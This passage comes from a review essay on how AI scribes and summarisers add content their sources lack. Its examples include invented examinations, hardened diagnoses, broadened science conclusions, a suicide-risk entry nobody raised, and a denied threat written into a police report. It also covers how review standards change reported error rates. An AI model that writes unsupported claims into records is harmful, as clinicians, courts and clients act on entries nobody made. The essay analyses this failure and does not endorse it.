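The sample note contains other doubtful details. It gives the patient a "15 pack-year history" of smoking, and a pack-year means a pack a day for a year. He said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years. If he smoked half a pack a day, the note's figure is twice his actual exposure. The note also records "Peptic ulcer disease" as a finding, although the tier table lists it as "likely" and the doctor had just told the patient that he needed tests.

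These cases fall into a gap in the rule, which allows inferences that a trained clinician would make and forbids those with no basis, but doesn't cover the many guesses in between. In the table's example of an unacceptable guess, the patient reports no family history, which contradicts the note, so the example doesn't help to place the boundary.

The match with the human annotators is weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper compares average rates, 9.1% and 10.4%, and two reviewers can each flag ten claims in a hundred without flagging any of the same ones. The paper gives two examples to show that the second judge still catches real fabrications. Both judges rejected claims of a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, neither of which is in the sample note. These errors are blatant, so they don't show how the second judge handles plausible ones.

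Another reason to distrust a language model as the judge of another model's inferences is that both have learned from much the same medical literature. If the writer associates ibuprofen and stomach pain with ulcers, the judge probably does too. Looking up the diagnosis in a medical database only confirms that the symptoms fit a recognised disease. The most typical guesses will therefore pass most easily, even when the patient isn't typical. Augnito did not test for this, so it remains a suspicion. The company also sells scribes, so it has a commercial interest in a standard that cuts their apparent error rate by three quarters.

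### Whose inference is it?

Even if the judge is right about the medicine every time, the inferred diagnosis can still misreport what the doctor thought. Augnito's test is whether a trained clinician would conclude that the patient has an ulcer, but the Assessment section is supposed to record whether this clinician did. The doctor may have suspected an ulcer, or may have thought reflux more likely and wanted to rule out an ulcer first, and the transcript is consistent with both. Fox and colleagues report that Australia's regulator also makes this distinction, treating a scribe as a medical device if it generates a diagnosis that the clinician did not state.

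Vachhani and colleagues reply that a strictly literal note would be "clinically incomplete and potentially dangerous". They worry that developers who train models against a literal standard will suppress reasoning that belongs in a good note. The concern is reasonable. The doctor in their example stopped one drug, started another and ordered a test for a cause of ulcers, and these decisions make little sense without the suspicion behind them. A colleague who found the Assessment blank would have to reconstruct that suspicion. Doctors also don't want to voice every thought in front of a worried patient just so the software can record it.

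But the doctor should complete an incomplete draft, because the doctor knows what belongs there. The scribe can also include a good deal without guessing. For example, "Burning upper stomach pain with daily ibuprofen use; testing for *H. pylori* as a possible cause of ulcers" explains the plan using only information from the conversation. The software can also suggest a diagnosis if it labels it as a suggestion. Completeness is a good reason to offer doctors an inference, but not to score it as though they had made it.

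It also applies less to facts than to judgements. A missing diagnosis may leave a plan unexplained, but the stomach patient's care doesn't depend on a guess about how many cigarettes he smoked. Reviewers could avoid much of the dispute by reporting inferences as a separate category, so that readers can work out the rate with or without them.

### The same suspected errors under four standards

Fox and colleagues measured how much the review standard affects the results of their own census. They took 115 of its 565 notes, which contained 1,295 suspected errors. The census had stored separate verdicts from its two AI reviewers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, so they could compare what each would have counted alone with what the full panel counted. They then had Claude Opus 5 review the same suspected errors again, with the same notes and transcripts but a different instruction.

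The reviewer's original, strict instruction was to reject anything arguable. Acceptable excuses included justified clinical inference, paraphrase, normal documentation conventions and lack of clinical importance. The new, lenient instruction was to uphold anything a reasonable colleague would want corrected before the note went on file, "even if it is minor, arguable, or a matter of documentation practice".

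| Review standard | Suspected errors upheld | Notes with at least one | Upheld errors per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 alone, strict | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.5 alone, strict | 230 (17.8%) | 54.8% | 2.00 |
| Full panel, strict | 134 (10.3%) | 27.8% | 1.17 |
| Claude Opus 5 alone, lenient | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% | 8.90 |

Changing the instruction led Claude Opus 5 to uphold 902 errors it had previously rejected, and it rejected none it had previously upheld. Adding the second reviewer and the tiebreak changed the share upheld by only one percentage point. The choice of model mattered more than these additions, as GPT-5.5 flagged twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 with the same strict instruction.

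The 79.0% is the share of suspicions that the reviewer upheld, and the search behind those suspicions was designed to collect too many, so the figure is not an error rate for the scribes. The 96.5% is a share of notes, but it covers faults of every kind, so it doesn't mean that nearly every note contains an addition. A note can be counted because one sentence is under the wrong heading. In this sample, the panel upheld 4.3% of the complaints about text under the wrong heading, and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%.

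Comparisons between products also changed. The share of suspected errors upheld was about 4.5 times as high for the worst product as for the best under the strict panel, but only 1.2 times as high under the lenient instruction, and Scribes B and C swapped places in the ranking. A hospital choosing between those two on error rates alone could pick either one from the same notes, depending on which standard was applied.

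"Strict" means opposite things in the two studies. Augnito's strict judge flagged anything in the note that the transcript didn't state, which produced a high rate. Fox and colleagues got a low rate because their census panel was strict about what it called an error, and excused the note whenever it could.

Neither experiment shows how much inference alone contributes. Augnito also changed its treatment of paraphrase, and the lenient instruction in the census removed every excuse on the list at once. Removing only "justified clinical inference" and keeping the other excuses would measure the effect of inference directly.

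The census suggests that the standard matters most for additions where a reviewer has to judge how firmly the conversation supports a claim. The panel had instructions to resolve doubts in the scribe's favour. It upheld 8.0% of the suspected cases where the patient's history appeared as an examination finding, and an even smaller share of the suspected hardening. It upheld 32.2% of the suspected errors in doses and measurements, which a reviewer can check against a number in the transcript. The lenient reviewer upheld at least 63% of the suspected errors in every category large enough to compare.

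Fox and colleagues conclude that neither standard is the correct one and that a rate means little without the instructions behind it. That is right for the many disputed entries, but some entries are errors under any standard, such as a physical examination recorded for a telephone call. The lenient reviewer also upheld all 134 of the errors that the panel had upheld. The 96.5% is higher than the 27.8% because the lenient reviewer upheld another 889 suspected errors as well.

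The rate also depends on how severe an error must be to count. In the University of California, Davis pilot by Taylor and colleagues, doctors found hallucinations in 11.5% of the notes they assessed, but 94.7% of the same notes were free of significant errors, according to Medical Economics (2026).

### Would clinicians settle it?

Doctors disagree with one another about what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues cite an August 2026 preprint by Bergman and colleagues, all of whom work for the scribe vendor whose product they evaluated. The preprint covers 385 paired consultations in five countries. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working without its help found errors in 6.2% of the same notes.

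The gap may exist because the clinicians overlooked errors, or because the automated reviewer flagged things that clinicians consider acceptable. Augnito's experiment found a similar gap, with 35.2% for the literal judge and 10.4% for people, which Vachhani and colleagues attribute to the judge. Fox and colleagues treat the Bergman result as a warning that people may miss errors. Neither pair of numbers is enough to determine which explanation is right.

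The number of errors counted also seems to depend on whether reviewers are shown suspected errors or have to find them, since it is easier to agree that a line is wrong than to notice it. The two clinicians who checked the census upheld almost every error they were shown, whereas those in Bergman's preprint had to find the errors themselves and found few.

A second preprint by Bergman and colleagues, also cited in the census, asked ten clinicians whether flagged errors were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance. If the clinicians judged half of the flags genuine, two of them would agree on 50% of the flags by chance, and an AC1 of 0.24 would mean that they agreed on about 62%. Whether a flag counts as an error therefore depends heavily on which clinician judges it.

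Physicians' notes also contain unsupported content when judged by the same standard. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, compared them with notes from an AI scribe made by the company Suki for 97 outpatient visits. Two evaluators judged each note without knowing its origin. The study found hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

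The physicians had not attended the visits and wrote from the same recordings and transcripts as the software, so they could not have recorded things they saw but nobody said. Evaluators still found invented content in one in five of their notes. This gives some support to Augnito's view that note-writing involves inference whoever does it. But the scribe's rate was 11 percentage points higher under the same standard, so human habits don't explain all of its invented content. The comparison is also narrow, because only five physicians wrote the reference notes, one for each specialty.

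Palm and colleagues reported very high agreement between evaluators on the hallucination question, at 0.94 where 1 is perfect. However, their statistic compares the spread of answers with what random answering would produce, and it doesn't account for agreement that arises because most answers are "no". Suki's own later *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal* gives another reason to doubt the figure. It describes a test of the same type of questionnaire on 84 paired notes, in which "no one could agree" on what counted as a hallucination. A data-formatting bug had originally hidden the worst disagreement. In an older study that Fox and colleagues cite, two sets of questionnaire ratings for 220 emergency department notes had a correlation of 0.07.

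Researchers have no common standard either. In *Validating Digital Scribes*, Kerimoğlu, Notermans and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies that tested scribes and found that none had used an established, published validation framework.

### From sentences to notes

Even when two studies agree on what an error is, they can report very different rates because they count different things. Take the lowest figure for scribe-style notes, the 1.47% of sentences that Asgari and colleagues found unsupported. Suppose that a note has 25 sentences and that each has the same 1.47% chance of being wrong, regardless of the others. The chance that all 25 are right is 0.9853 multiplied by itself 25 times, or about 69%. The share of notes with at least one unsupported sentence is therefore

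1 − (1 − 0.0147)^25 ≈ 0.31, or 31%.

The same sentence rate gives about 14% for notes of 10 sentences and 52% for notes of 50. A vendor that quotes 1.47% and a critic who quotes 31% could be describing the same notes. The 31% figure is close to the census's 31.3% only by coincidence, since the census used a different standard and counted omissions too, and assuming a different note length would have changed the 31%.

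The calculation's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent. A scribe that invents an examination may write several sentences about it. If it gets the patient's sex wrong in the first line, it may repeat the mistake throughout. A poor recording can also cause errors across a whole note. The worst set-ups that Asgari and colleagues tested probably also produced more than their share of the errors.

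When errors cluster like this, fewer notes contain one, but each affected note contains more. Without assuming independence, we know only that 25-sentence notes have an average of 0.37 unsupported sentences each. If no note had more than one, about 37% of notes would be affected. If every sentence in the affected notes were unsupported, only 1.47% of notes would be affected. The 31% estimate, which assumes independence, is near the top of that range.

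The census allows a rough check. It contains an estimated 265 distinct errors, or 0.47 per note. If those errors had fallen at random, about 37% of the notes would have contained at least one, but 31.3% did. Other ways of grouping the findings give between 352 and 529 distinct errors, which, if spread at random, would have affected between 46% and 61% of notes. The errors were clustered on all of these estimates, so the true share in the sentence example is probably below 31%. How far below depends on how many unsupported sentences each note contained, which Asgari and colleagues did not publish.

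## Do summaries outside medicine show the same additions?

Language models also summarise research papers, answer questions about the news, and write up encounters for social workers and police officers. Some of their additions are judgements rather than wrong facts, for example that a client is thinking of suicide or that a drug works in general. Only the research on science summaries measures how often this happens. The evidence from social work and policing is mostly single cases.

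### Research papers

In a 26-week trial, young people with type 2 diabetes controlled their blood sugar better on a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide than on a placebo. The paper's conclusion gave the doses, the length of the trial and the other diabetes medicines the patients were taking. Meta's model LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary omitted those details, all of which limited the finding, so its claim was broader than the researchers'.

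In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for changes like this in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models summarised 200 abstracts, half from medical journals and half from multidisciplinary science journals, and 100 full-length medical articles. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2 were in wide use when the study began in January 2024. The other six, tested in March 2025, were ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek.

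A conclusion counted as generalised if it had at least one of these features:

- It was a generic, a statement about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- It described the result in the present tense, as a standing fact, instead of in the past tense, as something that happened in one sample.
- It recommended an action.

Two researchers coded every text. A third, who didn't know where each summary came from, coded 100 of them and largely agreed. The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts had a generalised conclusion when the abstract had none. Each column is for a different prompt: a plain request for a summary, an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step, and an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

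| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 57 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 58 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 51 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 26 | 8 |

Twenty of the 100 abstracts already had a generalised conclusion, which left 80 that a summary could broaden. With the plain request, LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened 71 of them. The reverse change, from broad to narrow, never occurred in more than seven summaries out of 100.

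Peters and Chin-Yee report that the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, and they recommend Claude for summarising science. That is fair for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the accuracy prompt. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably broadened conclusions too, though it did better than most of the other models. It gave a generalised conclusion in 40 of its 100 summaries, twice as many as the abstracts contained, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064).

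### When the prompt asked for accuracy

Overall, telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with the plain request (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The effect varied a great deal by model. DeepSeek's count of generalised conclusions rose from 29 to 67, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 14 to 8. LLaMA 3.3 70B was already near the maximum with the plain request, so its count had little room to rise.

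Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to the way people who try not to think of a pink elephant end up thinking of one, though they add that nobody has tested the idea on language models. Their result also concerns a single, rather vague instruction. "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" does not specify that changing "did" to "does" counts as an inaccuracy. A prompt to use the past tense and include the sample size might have worked better, but they did not try one.

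### How much of this is advice?

Of the three changes, added advice is the closest to overreach in a clinical note, and it was the rarest. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the changes for the four older models on all 200 abstracts. With the plain request, each model turned a description into a recommendation in three to six summaries. Each model slightly more often dropped a recommendation that the researchers had made, in four to ten summaries. Changes of tense and changes to a generic were far more common. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, made 41 changes of tense and 51 changes to a generic, but added advice only five times. The study has no such breakdown for the newer models, so they may add advice more often.

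The examples of added advice also vary in seriousness. One abstract described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" in patients who already had heart disease, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went only slightly further by writing that the diet "should be considered" for them. Another paper said its findings had "immediate implications for government communicators". Claude 2 turned this into a suggestion that communicators consider more formal designs, which tells readers what to do.

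Many of the tense changes are milder still. A trial found that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one kind of extra heartbeat, and ChatGPT wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. Scientists often write that way themselves, and 54% of the 200 abstracts already had a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee judged the summaries against the original text, on the grounds that someone who asks only for a summary should get the paper's own scope. They did not assess whether the evidence justified any of the broader claims. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch calls the study careful but advises caution about its conclusions, starting with its choice of standard.

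The definition suits a task that requires faithfulness to the source. If the researchers limited a claim to their sample, a summary that removes the limit has added something, even if the broader claim is true. But the count gives a change of tense the same weight as a treatment recommendation, so the total of 71 broadened conclusions is a poor measure of harm.

### The comparison with human summaries

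*NEJM Journal Watch* publishes short summaries of medical research, written by experts for doctors. Peters and Chin-Yee took 100 articles that it had covered and collected 600 summaries of them from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The human summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain a generalised conclusion. The odds of containing one were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the human ones.

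An odds ratio of 4.85 means that the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries, not that such conclusions were five times as common. If 30% of the human summaries had contained one, the same ratio would put the models at about 68%, a little over twice as many, which is still a large gap. The gap may be smaller when the models are compared with other writers, as Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge, because university press offices have reasons to exaggerate that *Journal Watch* does not.

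All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier, and the newer ones mostly did worse than the older ones, so it matters whether that trend has continued. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a later survey, compared how laypeople, scientists and language models rate scientific conclusions. The models gave higher ratings than either group of people. ChatGPT-5 also preferred generics for reporting science, while the human respondents clearly disliked them. This suggests that the preference survived into later models, but it doesn't show how often those models broaden a conclusion when they write a summary, because rating a sentence is a different task from writing one.

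### News

Suppose a newspaper reports that a minister resigned two days after an audit, and an AI assistant writes that she resigned "after a damaging audit". The article does not call the audit damaging or say that it caused the resignation. Journalists call this editorialising, which means adding opinion or emphasis that the source does not contain.

The largest test of AI assistants on news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages. They scored editorialising separately from sourcing and accuracy, but the figures that attracted attention were for the other two. Library Learning Space reports that 31% of the answers had serious sourcing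 problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems, which include outdated information as well as invented details.

Neither figure measures how often assistants editorialise. An assistant can credit a true statement to the wrong broadcaster without adding anything to the story, or cite the right article but add the word "damaging". Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, but poor sourcing accounted for much of that. A companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC also separates the two, listing invented links and inaccurate attributions as problems with sources and over-confident tone under a different heading.

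An earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, came closer to measuring faithfulness. Peters and Chin-Yee cite its misrepresentation rates as 15% for ChatGPT, 17% for Perplexity, 27% for Copilot and 34% for Gemini. Misrepresentation is broader than addition, since an answer can also misrepresent an article by leaving out important parts.

Answering a question about the news is also a looser task than summarising one article. An assistant asked why a minister resigned may combine several reports, so a sentence that is missing from one article may come from another. The user has also asked for an explanation, which invites some interpretation. Unless researchers fix the sources in advance, they can't be certain which statements are additions. A high error rate for news assistants is therefore weak evidence about how the same models would handle a single document.

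The EBU and BBC found some improvement between the two studies. In October 2025, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

### Social work

Social workers use much the same software as doctors, and the record it drafts may influence what support a client gets. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied these tools in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr's commentary on the findings (2026).

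Social Work Today reports that one social worker described a summary that "indicated that there was suicidal ideation". The social worker said the client had not talked about suicidal thoughts or plans at any point. The entry is a fabrication if nothing in the conversation suggested suicidal thoughts, and an inference if the client had sounded hopeless. Either way, it is overreach, because judging whether a client is at risk is the social worker's job. A colleague who believed the entry might start an urgent intervention that the client did not need.

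The evidence for this case comes from someone who was in the conversation and would probably remember a client talking about suicide, so the account is credible. But the study relied on interviews and did not compare records with recordings, so it doesn't show how often this happens. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, written for the institute, Parker (2026) sees great potential in the tools but warns of serious consequences if nobody reviews their output properly. According to the institute's report, as quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, the tools create "new mechanisms for people's experiences to be misrepresented" in official records.

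Drafts can also make a situation look less serious than it is. A child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court. The state's information commissioner found that the report contained inaccurate personal information and was "downplaying the risks to the child", according to iTnews' *Vic case worker used ChatGPT to draft child protection report*. The errors did not change the outcome of the case. A model has more freedom when drafting a court report than when summarising a conversation, but a wrong estimate of risk is the same kind of error in both.

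The London School of Economics' *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* describes the university's research on AI summaries of case notes. The models used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men than for women, and were more likely to omit similar needs in women or describe them in milder terms. A social worker who read one of these summaries might find every sentence defensible, because the bias appears only when someone compares many summaries of similar cases. It is mainly a problem of omission and emphasis, so a reviewer who checks for unsupported sentences would miss most of it.

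### Police reports

Draft One, made by the company Axon, does for police officers what a scribe does for doctors. It transcribes body-camera audio and drafts a report, which the officer edits and approves. Fradella and White (2026) report in *AI is writing police reports* that hundreds of American police departments use it. In a pilot in Warren, Michigan, some officers had to write as little as 10% of the narrative themselves.

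Fradella and White describe an error that Australia's ABC News reported in October 2026. Draft One wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had "previously made threats against" a woman's life. In the body-camera footage, the woman said there had been no threats. An officer found the error by comparing the draft with the footage while testing the software on a past case.

Threats came up in the conversation only because the woman denied them. The error resembles the one in the medical note that recorded a thumb splint the clinician had considered and rejected. According to Police Magazine, Axon says that Draft One works strictly from the audio transcript and that the company has calibrated the model to prevent speculation and embellishment. But a model restricted to the transcript can still make this kind of error by taking a topic from the transcript and reversing what the speaker said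 about it.

A false history of threats could matter a great deal, because most American convictions come from guilty pleas and, as Fradella and White point out, the police report is often the main account used to resolve a case. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026), a study of the risks for England and Wales, shows that content a model adds to a witness statement can harm either side. The addition may make a weak case look strong enough to prosecute. If the case was already strong and the defence discovers the addition, the witness may lose credibility and a guilty person may go free.

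Some strange police drafts are not additions in this sense, because the words behind them were on the recording. HR Grapevine (2026) reports that a Draft One report in Heber City, Utah, suggested that an officer had turned into a frog. The film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background, and the software treated its words as part of the incident. An officer will notice that error at once, but an added sentence about earlier threats is much easier to miss because it looks like it belongs in a police report.

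Draft One can also leave judgements to the officer. A sample draft about a traffic stop in Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* has a marked blank where the officer should explain why they gave a warning instead of a ticket. The scribes in the census of commercial products tended to fill such gaps. One sample chosen by the vendor doesn't show how reliably the software leaves them blank.

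The best experiment on Draft One measures opinions of the reports. The criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues gave 80 police reports to 92 supervisors, who had approved such reports for an average of almost 22 years. Twenty of the reports were drafted with Draft One, according to the American Civil Liberties Union, which opposes the technology. The supervisors did not know which ones. Adams and colleagues found no reliable difference in overall quality, but the supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy (p = 0.038). Adams estimates that the difference would move a report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th.

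This evidence is modest because the study rated six qualities, and if they were independent, chance alone would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about a quarter of the time. All six estimates favoured the officers' own reports, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But a low accuracy rating may reflect an omission, a confusing sentence or an implausible detail, so the result doesn't measure how often additions occur.

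Measuring that rate from reports already on file would be difficult. The draft disappears when the officer closes the window, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Even with the camera footage, a researcher could not tell whether the software or the officer wrote an unsupported sentence. Running the software again on old footage, as the Australian officer did, avoids this problem, and a police force could do it for hundreds of cases.

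### What benchmark scores leave out

Developers and buyers often judge a model's faithfulness by its score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. The AI company Vectara has run a well-known benchmark for summaries since 2023. Each model summarises a set of articles that Vectara says it keeps private, and detection software looks for content that the articles do not support. This gives each model a hallucination rate. Vectara later introduced a harder version, aimed at models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. Rates on the new articles are not comparable with rates on the old ones.

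A single rate gives the same weight to all unsupported content. Suppose one model adds a harmless guess, such as calling a child the speakers' son, to five summaries in 100, and another adds a diagnosis or an accusation to only three. The second would rank higher on the leaderboard, but a hospital or police force should prefer the first. A developer could also improve a model's score by removing the harmless guesses and leaving the dangerous ones.

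Because the articles are private, developers cannot train their models on the test, but outsiders also cannot read the errors and sort them by severity.

Models tend to fill more gaps in conversations than in articles, so a low rate on articles may be a poor guide to the rate on interviews or consultations. A detector may also accept a broadened conclusion as supported, because "the drug is effective" is so close to "the drug was effective in this trial". A model that broadens conclusions could therefore do well on the benchmark and badly on Peters and Chin-Yee's test.

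### Comparison with medicine

The additions differ in form between settings. Scribes often add specific entries under a note's headings, such as a normal examination. Summaries of research have no such headings, and models mostly broaden the claims. Police reports and social work records are closer to medical notes because they also describe an encounter. The known cases resemble the additions in medical notes. In one, a denied threat was recorded as real, and in another, a risk was added that nobody had mentioned.

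The rates for science summaries and clinical notes can't be ranked, because Peters and Chin-Yee counted changes of tense and the scribe census counted omissions. Comparisons with human writers are somewhat more informative, because each study judged people and software by the same standard. In the test of Suki's scribe, the odds of a hallucination were about 1.8 times as high in the scribe's notes as in the physicians'. The ratio for science summaries was 4.85. The human writers of the science summaries were specialists writing for publication, so part of the difference may come from the people rather than the software.

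Some readers are also better placed than others to notice an addition. A doctor, social worker or police officer checking a draft was at the encounter and can remember some of it. Someone who asks for a summary of a paper has usually not read the paper. The original is often easy to get, but a reader has little reason to open it when the summary seems clear and confident.

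## Why do models add what was not asked for?

Medical notes, science summaries and police reports all contain additions, so a flaw in one product can't explain them. Several causes are plausible, and more than one may contribute to the same sentence. For example, Ms Hart's note includes "Neurological examination normal". The model may have learned from doctors' notes that include findings nobody said aloud. It may have written what usually follows a history of headaches, or filled the space under the heading "Objective". Its developers may have trained it to produce notes that look complete. These explanations lead to different predictions, so experiments could distinguish them, but researchers have run few such experiments.

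### Training on notes that contain more than their source

A developer can teach a model to write notes by showing it sources paired with notes that clinicians wrote, and adjusting it until its output resembles theirs. But the clinician often knew things that the source leaves out. For example, a note might give a dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, when the source mentions only the drug. The model can't find the dose in the source, so it can only get closer to the clinician's note by writing a likely one. After training on many such pairs, it will also write a likely dose for a new patient when nobody has stated one.

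In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) measured how much unsupported content such pairs contain, then removed it to see what changed. The source in each pair was a doctor's account of a hospital stay in Boston, and the target was the summary a doctor had written for that patient. Two senior medical students checked 100 of the summaries against the accounts. They found 271 facts that had no support in the accounts and 15 that contradicted them, a total of nearly three per summary.

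Most of these were probably not mistakes, because the doctors had the whole record and the students saw only one section of it. But a model in training is also given only that section, so the effect on it is the same whether or not they were mistakes.

The team then trained two copies of Meta's Llama 2 70B, one on the 100 original summaries and the other on the same summaries with the marked facts removed or replaced. When summarising 20 new cases, the copy trained on the originals produced 2.60 unsupported or wrong facts per summary, and the copy trained on the cleaned versions produced 1.55, about 40% fewer. Both left out almost the same number of key facts, so the second copy was not more accurate just because it wrote less.

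One published example closely resembles the metformin case. The source recorded only that the patient took the drug, but the copy trained on the originals included an instruction to increase it to 1,000 mg twice a day. The other copy gave an instruction to continue her usual medicines. Both wrongly included an instruction to keep taking antibiotics at home, which is common advice in such summaries.

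This is direct evidence that noisy examples cause additions, because the two copies differed only in their training texts. But the test was small, and the number of errors varied a lot between summaries. GPT-4 was given only five examples, in its prompt, and was less sensitive to them. Across the 20 cases, it made 14 errors with the original examples, 8 with cleaned ones and 9 with none.

Other collections of clinicians' notes also contain material that a model could not find in the source. *ACI-BENCH* (2023), which supplied the census's American visits, reports how many sentences in each note match a passage in the conversation. In a sample of real consultations, 16% of sentences had no match, or roughly ten in an average note. In the collection's own simulated visits, 5% had no match. Some of the unmatched sentences presumably record things the doctor saw or did without saying so. In the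 BBC study of news summaries, nearly three-quarters of the journalists' texts also contained material from outside the article.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind the census, is the most critical audit of clinicians' notes. It checked 98 clinician-written notes against their transcripts and found material discrepancies in every one. The British notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies and the American notes 7.1. Missing facts were the most common, followed by outright errors and then by hardening, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. A model that imitated these notes would learn to omit facts more than to harden them. That fits the human audits of scribes, most of which found more omissions than additions.

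Noisy examples can't be the whole explanation. Llama 2 still made an average of 1.55 errors per summary with the cleaned examples, and GPT-4 made some errors without seeing any examples. The study of everyday conversations by Ferracane and colleagues also suggests this. BART had trained on human-written summaries of conversations and almost never made circumstantial inferences, while the two language models were only given an instruction to summarise. If models learned to make such inferences mainly from human summaries, BART should have made more of them.

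### What usually comes next

A language model chooses each word according to how likely it is, given the text so far. If the source states a fact, that fact usually determines the next words. If it doesn't, the model relies on patterns it learned in training, which favour whatever is typical. One-sided headaches, nausea and a darkened room often appear in the same texts as "migraine", so "migraine" becomes a likely word even if the doctor never says it.

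Additions from prior knowledge should therefore be plausible, and many are. In one conversation that Ferracane and colleagues studied, a speaker says "I will vote for Biden anyway", and the summary gives the full name, Joe Biden. The first name can only have come from the model's training. *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts* (2025) reports that the open model Qwen2.5 recorded a patient's age as 45, although the hospital report gave no age. In the same summary, the model wrote that the patient had received antibiotics for 24 hours, when staff had monitored the patient without antibiotics for longer than that.

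In every case of invented identity that Fox and colleagues verified, the scribe had likewise filled an unknown field with a specific detail. They did not count how often the scribes correctly left a field blank, so the finding does not show how often scribes invent a detail when one is missing.

*Beyond Literal Summarization* adds that models trained to follow instructions tend to produce believable content that nobody can verify, whereas earlier models produced obvious fabrications. Ferracane's comparison of GPT-4 with BART supports this, but the two models differ in size, training text and instruction tuning, so the comparison can't show that broader knowledge caused the guesses.

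Some researchers have looked inside the model for signs that it is relying less on the source. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) scores each sentence of a clinical summary using the model's attention, the computation that weighs earlier text as the model chooses each word. In one example, a patient has a cough among other symptoms, and the doctor diagnoses diabetes insipidus, a disorder of the body's water balance. The summary adds that the cough is probably caused by the underlying condition, which the doctor never said. A colleague who believed this might not investigate the cough.

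That sentence had the lowest score in the summary, 0.015, compared with 0.025 for the opening sentence, which the source supported. The theory predicts this, since a model that relies on general patterns should draw less on the source. But the score fell with each successive sentence, so the low-scoring sentence's position may explain the drop as well as its content does.

Prior knowledge also fails to explain some of the strangest errors in the census. Scribes gave a patient with an inaudible name the name of a chemotherapy drug and described a John Smith as a woman. If they wrote only what was likely, they would have chosen a common name and described John Smith as a man. Prior knowledge better explains the error in a note about a patient whose symptoms began "last December". The scribe wrote December 2025, a natural guess because it was the most recent December, even though the patient's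 age, given in the conversation, ruled that year out.

To test the theory, researchers could take a transcript, change one detail so that the typical conclusion becomes wrong, and see whether the model still writes that conclusion. None of these studies did this.

### Headings with nothing to go under them

A template may contain the heading "Examination" even when no examination took place. In most of the notes a model was trained on, findings follow that heading, so the model is likely to write findings there. The conversation often contains something that looks suitable, such as a patient's description of her own rash, which the model can move under the heading and reword as something the doctor observed.

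This would explain why two of the census's scribes recorded examinations for remote consultations, why a home temperature reading appeared among the measured vital signs, and why "no masses found" appeared in Ontario's tests.

American payment rules may have strengthened the habit. Until 2021, the price of a visit depended more heavily on how much history and examination the doctor documented, according to Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*. Doctors therefore had a financial reason to write a full examination section. A model trained on notes from that period would have had few examples of an empty one. This link is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

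The census offers some evidence against template pressure. Scribe A wrote every note twice, from two templates, and the rates of findings were almost identical, at 0.447 and 0.461 per note. It also often omitted diagnoses that the doctor had stated, which a product under pressure to fill every section should not do. But both templates belonged to the same product, and Fox and colleagues did not choose them to test the effect of headings. If the headings were similar, both templates would exert similar pressure.

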